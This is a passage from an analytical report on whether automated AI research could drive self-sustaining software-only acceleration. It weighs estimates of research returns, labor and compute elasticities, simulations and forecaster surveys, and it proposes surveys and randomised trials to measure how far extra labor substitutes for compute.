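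The same problem affects what can be inferred about bottlenecks from the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a roughly twofold speed-up from labor as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute already makes extra labor nearly useless. He thinks the shortage could still become severe later, and that some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of effort. His inference also requires that experimental compute did not rise faster than before, because even if labor and compute must be used in fixed proportions, doubling both doubles research effort.

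## Putting the rival numbers into a model of software-only acceleration

The disagreements about labor, compute and algorithms matter for software-only acceleration only if they change the strength of the whole feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in chips or human staff:

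returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

All three factors are elasticities, and r is the returns to research. Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.4%. The 1% efficiency gain then raises research effort by 0.8%, so growth accelerates only if 0.8 × r is above 1. The simple threshold of r = 1 applies when the first two elasticities multiply to 1.

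Under this condition, even fully automated research slows down if the product is below 1, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses scores on many benchmarks to place AI models on one scale. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so the response of research effort to capability is simply the percentage gain in effort per index point. Their values for the other two factors are:

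- Returns to research: 1, because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
- Response of capability to efficiency: 6.5. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 index points, which is 6.5 × ln 2, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. Scale-dependent progress would weaken this assumption.

Since 1 / (1 × 6.5) is 0.154, each index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

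Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the time of the earlier model and a fourfold uplift at the time of the later one. The gain per point is therefore ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.56% to research effort and the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

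The fourfold uplift comes from Anthropic's staff poll about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are based on Opus 4.8, so the two don't quite match. If uplift was already 1.3 in early 2025, as METR's respondents recalled, the gain per point falls to 7%.

The 9% is also an average, while the condition depends on how much the next point adds. If uplift had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of those 4 would have added 17%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. They cite a comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers 50% of the time and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

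Another method avoids self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labor as the number of AI copies multiplied by a quality factor, and derive from earlier Epoch AI estimates that one index point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more copies. Assuming cost minimisation, the gain in total effort is that percentage multiplied by AI labor's share of research spending. For each point to raise total effort by 15%, AI labor would have to account for at least half of research spending, and slightly more than all of it at the low end of the copies range. Staff now account for 25% to 41% of the budgets examined earlier. If AI took over that entire share, each point would raise effort by 4% to 12%, which is below the 15% threshold.

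### Which disputed input decides the result

The next table, calculated for this report, varies the inputs on which the evidence conflicts and holds fixed the 6.5, the 16 points and the yearly tripling of research effort. "Loop strength" is the product of the three factors and must exceed 1.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | AI uplift | Share of labor gains reaching total effort | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point | Loop strength |
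|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4 | 1 | 23% | 8.7% | 0.38 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 1 | 15% | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 1 | 15% | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | 4 | 0.4 | 15% | 3.5% | 0.23 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 1 | 7.3% | 8.7% | 1.18 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 1 | 7.3% | 4.3% | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 0.4 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 0.47 |

The only row that passes combines Anson Ho's tenfold rate, which raises r to 2.1, with a fourfold uplift that carries over in full to research effort. But uplift is a gain in people's output, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that total effort therefore rises by less, so their 9% is an upper limit for a fourfold uplift.

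The weight on labor therefore matters most. At a weight of 0.4, efficiency would have to grow about 130-fold a year for a fourfold uplift to pass, far above any published central estimate. Even with tenfold growth, a fourfold uplift passes only if labor's weight is at least 0.85. If labor is the only input, the uplift required over the 16 points is 3.2 with tenfold growth and 12 with threefold growth. If labor's weight is 0.4, the required uplift is 19 with tenfold growth and 470 with threefold growth.

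The 12 happens to match what Anthropic's staff were informally reporting by November 2026. But the staff were using newer internal models, which had presumably gained more than 16 points, so the gain per point was probably below the threshold.

Setting the labor weight at 0.4 also holds the number of experiments fixed. If better algorithms proportionally reduced the compute each experiment needs, loop strength would rise by another 0.6 × r. At a fourfold uplift, it would then be 0.83 with threefold growth in efficiency and 1.7 with tenfold growth. The result depends on whether experiments that use less compute stay informative, and there is little evidence on that.

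The speed of algorithmic progress matters less than the table suggests, because the table's first column and the response of 6.5 are not independent. Their product is the number of index points that better algorithms add each year, which is about 7 with threefold growth and 15 with tenfold growth. If Claude's 16-point gain took 15 to 18 months, it gained only 11 to 13 points a year, including the contribution of extra training compute, so tenfold growth and a response of 6.5 can hardly both be right for that period.

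The loop sustains itself if better algorithms, by improving AI, make research effort grow as fast as it did in the past through hiring and chip purchases. A fourfold uplift in 15 to 18 months is growth of 2.5- to 3-fold a year, close to the historical tripling. But if half of the improvement came from algorithms, loop strength is only 0.42 to 0.50, before any deduction for labor's weight.

Passing the test might still produce only a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part initially uses half the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient makes the whole process only 1.98 times as efficient. They also consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate on easily checked work, such as optimising code, before it accelerates on work that matters much to the wider economy.

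### What a full simulation adds

The condition indicates whether progress would accelerate, but not how far it would go. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden address that question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They simulate a company after AI has replaced its researchers and raised its labor 900-fold, as in Forethought's interviews, while its stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

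| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| Returns to research labor, with compute fixed | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Elasticity of speed to parallel labor | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The model's returns parameter already includes labor's weight. At the medians, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, so r as usually defined (λ/β) is 2.4. Multiplying by labor's weight of 0.5 gives returns to labor alone of 1.2. Progress accelerates at first in about 60% of the draws. The returns then fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at the limit of what software can achieve.

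Davidson and Houlden conclude that software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but is unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. They put the chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months at about 40% and 10%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

The model would give almost the same one-year results if the pace of software progress stayed constant after the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software normally provides half of all AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, and fitting in ten years requires a factor of 20. In their range for the initial speed-up, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, 60% of the draws are already above 6 and 17% are above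 20.

Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, three years of progress would fit into four months in about 21% of draws, roughly half the simulated share. Over a full year, however, the headline result mainly reflects the immediate speedup from 900 times the labor. With the equal weights and σ of 0.71 used earlier, that increase would make research only 4.8 times as fast, so achieving three years of progress in one would also require acceleration.

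For the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden draw partly on the five interviews already described. The interviewees' average answer was a fivefold speed-up overall, which Davidson and Houlden translate into a tenfold speed-up for software. Their own Cobb-Douglas model gives 15-fold, because they assume that faster thinking, unlike extra copies, causes no duplicated work. They chose a lower median of 8 to be conservative. That median implies a labor elasticity of 0.31, in the middle of the range that budgets suggest.

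Their median for the returns to labor depends on a longer series of adjustments. They start from about 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4 with adjustments much like Eth and Davidson's. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and then to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030.

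The cut from 4 to 3 is small for a model that weights labor and compute equally. If experimental compute in computer vision had grown as fast as the number of researchers, those weights would imply a cut to 2. The remaining steps would then lead to about 0.8, and progress would slow in the median case. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut partly on the grounds that the number of frontier-sized experiments was not growing. Anyone who rejects that argument should expect the initial jump to fade.

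The limit on software is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. They then add a factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for improving on the brain, which learns from little data and has to fit inside a skull. They say this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Developers also need time to train each new model. In one version of the simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training as progress accelerates, and the results barely change. Such an assumption matters because, as Ord proves, growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes three months and successive generations improve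 AI by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, growth is much faster than exponential, but AI still has a finite level of ability on every future date.

### Better AI or cheaper AI

The models so far assume that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of that work it does per unit of compute.

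In his model, a software-only acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more of the automated tasks, but people remain a bottleneck on the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a yearly growth rate of 0.92 (2.5-fold growth) by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Assuming research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Counting only the 46% of horizon growth he attributes to software, he gets returns of 3.45.

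Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability of acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

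The estimate for capability looks too optimistic. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as Tadepalli assumes, it doubles 5.6 times in two years, which would cut the share of work that only humans can do by a factor of about 160. Research at the leading labs has not changed that much. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they probably overstate how quickly AI is taking over work such as choosing research directions.

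The efficiency estimate is even more fragile, because the model leaves out experimental compute. Replacing the growth of staff with the growth of total research effort at OpenAI (1.15 a year, from Ho and Whitfill's calculation) lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli's estimate also pools four growth rates, ranging from 0.09 a year for algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale to 1.17 for the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance on graduate-level science questions. Efficiency returns would be about 0.1 using only the lowest rate and about 1.4 using only the highest.

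### When better AI pays for more chips

Compute can be treated as fixed only for a limited time, because better AI also earns money that can buy chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, developed a general theory of growth with several such feedback loops at once. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to five stocks that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, data, and compute for training, for experiments and for running AI.

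A table of elasticities records how strongly each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much the loops together amplify growth, is greater than 1. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can therefore sustain it together.

In the version that Cunningham and colleagues work out, the strengths of three channels must add up to more than 1: the software loop, income spent on training compute and data, and income spent on compute for research. They give no estimate of the total, but a rough one is possible. Take r = 1, a fourfold uplift and a labor weight of 0.4, which gave a software loop of 0.23. If compute has the remaining weight of 0.6 and data is left out, the condition becomes

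0.23 + 6.5y + 3.9y > 1

where y is the proportional rise in income per index point. It holds if y is above 7.5%, which means that income must rise about 3.3-fold over 16 points.

Reaching 7.5% per index point is not very hard for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's faster, although investors still finance much of the spending and some of the revenue would have come without better models. The whole economy is far from reaching 7.5% for now. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the average respondent expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over three years.

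A company can accelerate by drawing chips and money away from others, but this can't continue for long unless the economy supplies more of both. Acceleration that relies on this new supply would also be slower than software-only acceleration, because someone has to manufacture the chips and build the data centres.

### What forecasters expect

Some experts have forecast acceleration without a formal model. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but they give no probabilities.

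In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts on AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

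The two groups' medians moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18%, when METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

These numbers are less pessimistic than they look beside Davidson and Houlden's 60%, which assumes that AI has already replaced every researcher. The pilot's experts also had to consider whether that would happen in time. If they agreed with the 60%, their 20% would imply roughly a one-in-three chance of automation early enough to count. This comparison is imprecise because the pilot required two years of rapid progress and allowed compute to grow.

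The forecasts also fit what budgets imply about labor. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster, so most of the acceleration would have to come from better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they would have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple. That would take 51 times as much labor at a labor elasticity of 0.41, and about 240,000 times as much at 0.13. Someone unsure which elasticity is right can reasonably regard a threefold acceleration by 2029 as possible but unlikely.

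With 18 participants, though, a few different answers could have changed either median. The forecasts were also made before METR judged, in October 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

A much larger group answered a different question in the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that this argument is broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even", defined as a 41% to 60% chance.

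Respondents disagreed widely, which the label doesn't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full results for 2016: 12% of respondents chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half the answers were "about even" or higher, so the median falls on the boundary between "about even" and "unlikely".

Respondents were more cautious about the near term. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. In 2016, the median was also 20% within two years, but 80% within thirty. These views are all consistent with expecting the loop to be real but to take several years.

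The survey answers about an explosion are also compatible with the researchers' apparently low opinion of extra labor. If ideas don't get harder to find, the median answers on halving the number of researchers imply that a tenfold speed-up needs roughly 90 to 240 times as much labor. A company that can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have more than that. The high medians for hardware don't conflict with an explosion either, because the argument in the survey doesn't hold the stock of chips fixed. Software-only acceleration does hold it fixed, so an "about even" answer is weak evidence for it.

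Interviews show more directly how researchers weigh compute against the feedback loop. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some who mentioned compute saw an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others saw a physical barrier. Sixteen interviewees expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

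Academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automating their work. Field and colleagues suggest that company researchers see progress first-hand and discuss these scenarios at work, but also that believers are more likely to join such companies, which have a financial interest in high expectations. Academics also told them that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Even so, the split suggests that the AI Impacts medians may be lower than they would be among company researchers, because that survey underrepresents industry.

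## Designing a survey or experiment that could narrow the gap

Much of the disagreement about software-only acceleration concerns how much extra labor adds when compute is fixed, which neither past surveys nor laboratories' purchases measure well. Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways to measure it. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labor and compute, which would be the most convincing method and the most expensive. Using AI labor in place of human labor in the experiment would cost less. A survey of research managers would be the cheapest option. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from such a survey or laboratory trial.

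A new study should start with the survey. Even if the managers' guesses are unreliable, they will give a rough idea of how large an effect a later experiment has to detect.

### Three questions for research managers

Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers how much more progress they would make with:

- twice the researchers and the same compute;
- twice the compute and the same researchers;
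- twice as much of both.

The answer to the question about doubling both inputs gives the returns to scale, λ. Doubling labor and compute together doubles research effort, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. For example, if a manager expects progress to be 1.6 times as fast, then λ = ln 1.6 / ln 2 = 0.68.

The other two answers then give σ, the elasticity of substitution. The analyst raises each to the power 1/λ, which converts it from speed to research effort. If F_L is the effort with doubled labor and F_K the effort with doubled compute, the research function that Whitfill and Wu use implies

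F_L^ρ + F_K^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ, where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

With equal weights on labor and compute, F_L and F_K are equal. If the manager expects doubling labor alone to make progress 1.25 times as fast, effort is 1.39 times as high, and the equation gives a σ of about 0.77. If the manager expects 1.26 times instead, σ is about 0.91.

For any weights, the analyst can also tell whether σ is above or below 1 by multiplying the two answers about doubling a single input. If the product is smaller than the answer about doubling both, σ is below 1, and if it is larger, σ is above 1. In the example, 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.56, which is less than 1.6, so σ is below 1. Answers of 1.17 for labor and 1.37 for compute multiply to about 1.6, so σ is close to 1. Those answers also imply a weight of two thirds for compute, which the analyst can compare with the laboratory's budget.

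Small errors in the answers change the result greatly. A manager who rounds 1.25 to one decimal place could write 1.2 or 1.3, which imply a σ of 0.43 or 3.1. With unlimited labor, research could become only about 5 times as fast if the answer is 1.25, but more than 100 times as fast if it is 1.26.

Questions about larger changes separate the possibilities much better. The table keeps λ at 0.68 and the weights equal.

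| σ | Speed with 2 times the labor | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 100 times the labor | Speed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 40% |
| 0.91 | 1.26 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 44% |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 57% |

If managers' answers about doubling labor have a standard deviation of 0.2, a survey would need about 1,600 managers to distinguish an average of 1.25 from one of 1.26. That is probably more managers than the leading laboratories employ. If their answers about 100 times the labor typically differ by a factor of two, about 20 managers would be enough to distinguish 2.9 from 4.0. But no manager has had 100 times the labor, and surveying more managers would not correct a mistake they all share.

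Large cuts are easier to judge from experience. At the 3.7-fold yearly growth that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI's compute, the company had a tenth of its current compute less than two years ago. In the formula, cutting compute to a tenth changes the ratio of labor to compute as much as having ten times the labor, so multiplying the answer about the cut by 10^λ should give the answer about ten times the labor. If a manager's answers fail this check badly, either the manager is guessing or the formula is wrong, and averaging the answers into a single σ would be a mistake.

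### Wording the questions

Several fixes follow from the problems with past surveys:

- Define progress. Managers could estimate, for example, how much less training compute they would need to match today's best model on a named set of tests.
- State the horizon, and say whether the extra staff are already trained when it begins.
- Say whether compute keeps growing, and distinguish compute for experiments from compute for the largest training run.
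- Say whether new researchers bring their own budget for running AI agents. If they do, the question changes compute as well as labor.
- Give every respondent all the questions, in random order. The calculation of σ compares one person's answers with each other, so medians from different groups of people are a poor substitute.

The horizon matters because ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency triples every year, r is 1 and doubling both inputs makes research 1.6 times as fast at first. The laboratory then makes 1.52 times as much progress, measured in doublings of efficiency, over three months, 1.37 times as much over one year and 1.19 times as much over three years. An analyst who mistook the one-year answer for the initial speed would estimate λ as 0.45 instead of 0.68.

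Asking about both three months and three years would help separate λ from r. The three-month answer would mostly reflect λ, while the three-year answer would be 1.10 if r were 0.5, 1.19 if r were 1 and 1.30 if r were 2. Historical estimates of r depend on uncertain growth rates for research effort. This method doesn't need those rates, but it still needs the growth rate of efficiency.

The question about doubling compute needs two versions. In the first, the largest training run stays at its present size, so the laboratory can run twice as many experiments near that size. In the second, the largest run also doubles, so the number of experiments the laboratory can run near the new size stays the same. If managers expect much less progress in the second version, near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu could not determine this from purchasing data.

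### Randomising labor and compute

A trial would measure progress directly instead of relying on managers' guesses. The simplest version has four groups of teams: one with the usual resources, one with twice the people, one with twice the compute, and one with both doubled. Comparing the groups' progress gives λ, σ and the weights, as in the survey.

The experiment's main cost comes from the number of teams it needs. The closest published experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives some idea of that cost. It tested how well AI models and 24 human experts design machine learning experiments. The model or expert proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100, a data-centre chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, and a run by the best model, Claude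 Opus 5.5, cost $282.

To check their method, Jaffe and Sherburn ran another model 48 times under each of two set-ups and estimated the ratio of its results at 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.67). That interval is too wide to detect a 1.25-fold effect. Detecting one would take about four times as many runs per group, spread over more tasks, since differences between tasks cause most of the uncertainty. If expert runs are equally noisy, a four-group trial with human experts would cost about $7 million, excluding pay for the second person in the larger teams. The same trial with AI would cost about $220,000.

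Results from such small projects may not apply to a frontier laboratory. Forty hours on one H100 cost about $100, roughly 1% of the cost of an expert's run, whereas compute accounts for more than half of OpenAI's research budget. The experts had plenty of time to think and very little compute, so a second expert might have contributed almost nothing, even if extra researchers are valuable at OpenAI.

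A laboratory could avoid this problem by running the trial on its own projects, but it would have to take chips away from work it considers promising. It would lose less by holding a lottery only among requests for compute that managers think are about equally good. Over many rounds, the results would show what extra compute adds to projects at the margin, but not what it adds to the laboratory's best project, which would get its chips anyway.

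Even a trial inside a laboratory can miss duplicated work across teams. If only one team doubles in size, its new members may repeat each other's work, but the trial provides little evidence of how much work would be duplicated if every team doubled at once. Teams also share discoveries, so a larger team can help its comparison group and make the effect of labor look too small.

### Using AI as the extra labor

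Using AI labor makes the trial cheaper, and AI labor is also the kind that matters for software-only acceleration. But results from today's AI may not apply to human researchers or future AI. METR (2026) had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading human contributors suggested that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labor. The agents' improvements cost less than this at first, but then the agents stopped finding more. People would have achieved more than the agents with budgets above a threshold of $0 to $3,000, depending on the model.

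An experiment with such agents would therefore understate what additional people could contribute. It could also make compute look like the bottleneck when in fact the agents had run out of ideas. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks this was partly because its set-up used chips inefficiently.

Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to measuring substitution by varying how much a model thought while keeping its compute for experiments fixed. In one version, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It then reached a given score with 1.38 times less compute, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% interval for the compute reduction runs from a factor of 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

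A follow-up could combine several levels of thinking with several compute budgets, such as 10, 40 and 160 hours. If extra thinking helped much less when compute was scarce, σ would be low. At a few hundred dollars a run, this is probably the best value of the experiments described here.

Another cheap design varies the number of agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for performance to results from one, two, four and eight agents working for up to 72 hours. The purpose was to decide how to split a fixed chip budget between more agents and more time, so adding agents also seems to add compute. These data can help estimate λ but not σ. The formula also assumes that performance approaches a perfect score as agents are added, so it can't be used to test whether progress stalls before that point.

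All these tasks have a clear score, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' results fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the measure. The compute that the best models need to match a given result, relative to the experts, has halved every 3.0 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results on the same runs has doubled only every 14.6 months. Whoever commissions a trial should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results.

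### Searching for better algorithms with few chips

Ho and Whitfill propose tests aimed more directly at software-only acceleration. To measure how strongly discovery depends on compute, researchers would look for algorithms that beat the state of the art while using little compute, and a funder could assign their compute budgets at random. Other experiments would check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and so whether the discoveries are useful at the frontier.

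The historical evidence is somewhat encouraging. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. But a count of innovations is a poor measure of their value. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the measured gains to two changes, so the half that needed more compute could account for most of the progress.

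Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that some innovations made small models worse than the baseline and only caught up with it as models grew. A study of research done with few chips should therefore retest both the successful ideas and a random sample of the rejected ones at larger scales. The compute needed rises steeply with scale. Ho and Whitfill concede that testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

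Labor can replace compute if researchers can predict results well enough to skip some experiments. A laboratory could test this with almost no new experiments by having both staff and models predict the results of large experiments in its archive. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 completed experiments. By their measure, models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Accurate predictions of large experiments would be evidence for a higher σ, but would not give its value.

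### Records that laboratories could publish

Laboratories already hold data that would replace several of the weakest assumptions in historical estimates. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and rates each one's feasibility and commercial sensitivity. The table matches five of them with the quantities they would help estimate.

| Record | What it would help to estimate | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
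|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, compute and other inputs | Weights on labor and compute | High | Moderate |
| Research staff by team and seniority | Growth in human research labor | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute by use, including AI that does research work | Growth in experimental compute, and AI's share of research labor | Moderate to high | High |
| Researchers' time by activity | Uplift, through the share of work that is coding | Moderate | Low to moderate |
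| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

The split of spending would be the easiest to publish, and it matters a great deal. Epoch AI can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from other expenses, so the 41% labor share calculated earlier counts the combined total as staff costs. If only half of that total went to staff, the labor share was 26%.

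Staff records should separate researchers from salespeople and product engineers, as Chan and colleagues recommend. This would improve the estimates of labor's weight and the growth rate of research effort, and therefore of r. Records of how compute is used would remove the need for Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute.

The biggest gap in the data is spending on the compute AI researchers use. With that figure, an analyst could estimate how much research effort rises when AI improves, without relying on staff members' own reports of uplift. To measure growth in algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues also want the training compute of models released since 2024, when many companies stopped disclosing it.

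Some figures may come from financial reporting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a step towards selling shares to the public, which would require the company to publish accounts regularly. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. A series of such totals would show how fast spending is growing and, after adjusting for wages and chip prices, how fast research effort is growing. Totals alone would not show how much weight to give labor and compute when measuring that effort.

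In a METR (2026) note on their paper, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say laboratories released a lot of useful data in the first half of the year but could release much more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive records to governments confidentially, with industry totals possibly made public. Those totals would be enough to estimate the average weights on labor and compute. To estimate σ, analysts would need each company's figures over several years, because they have to see how its mix of staff and chips changed as prices did.
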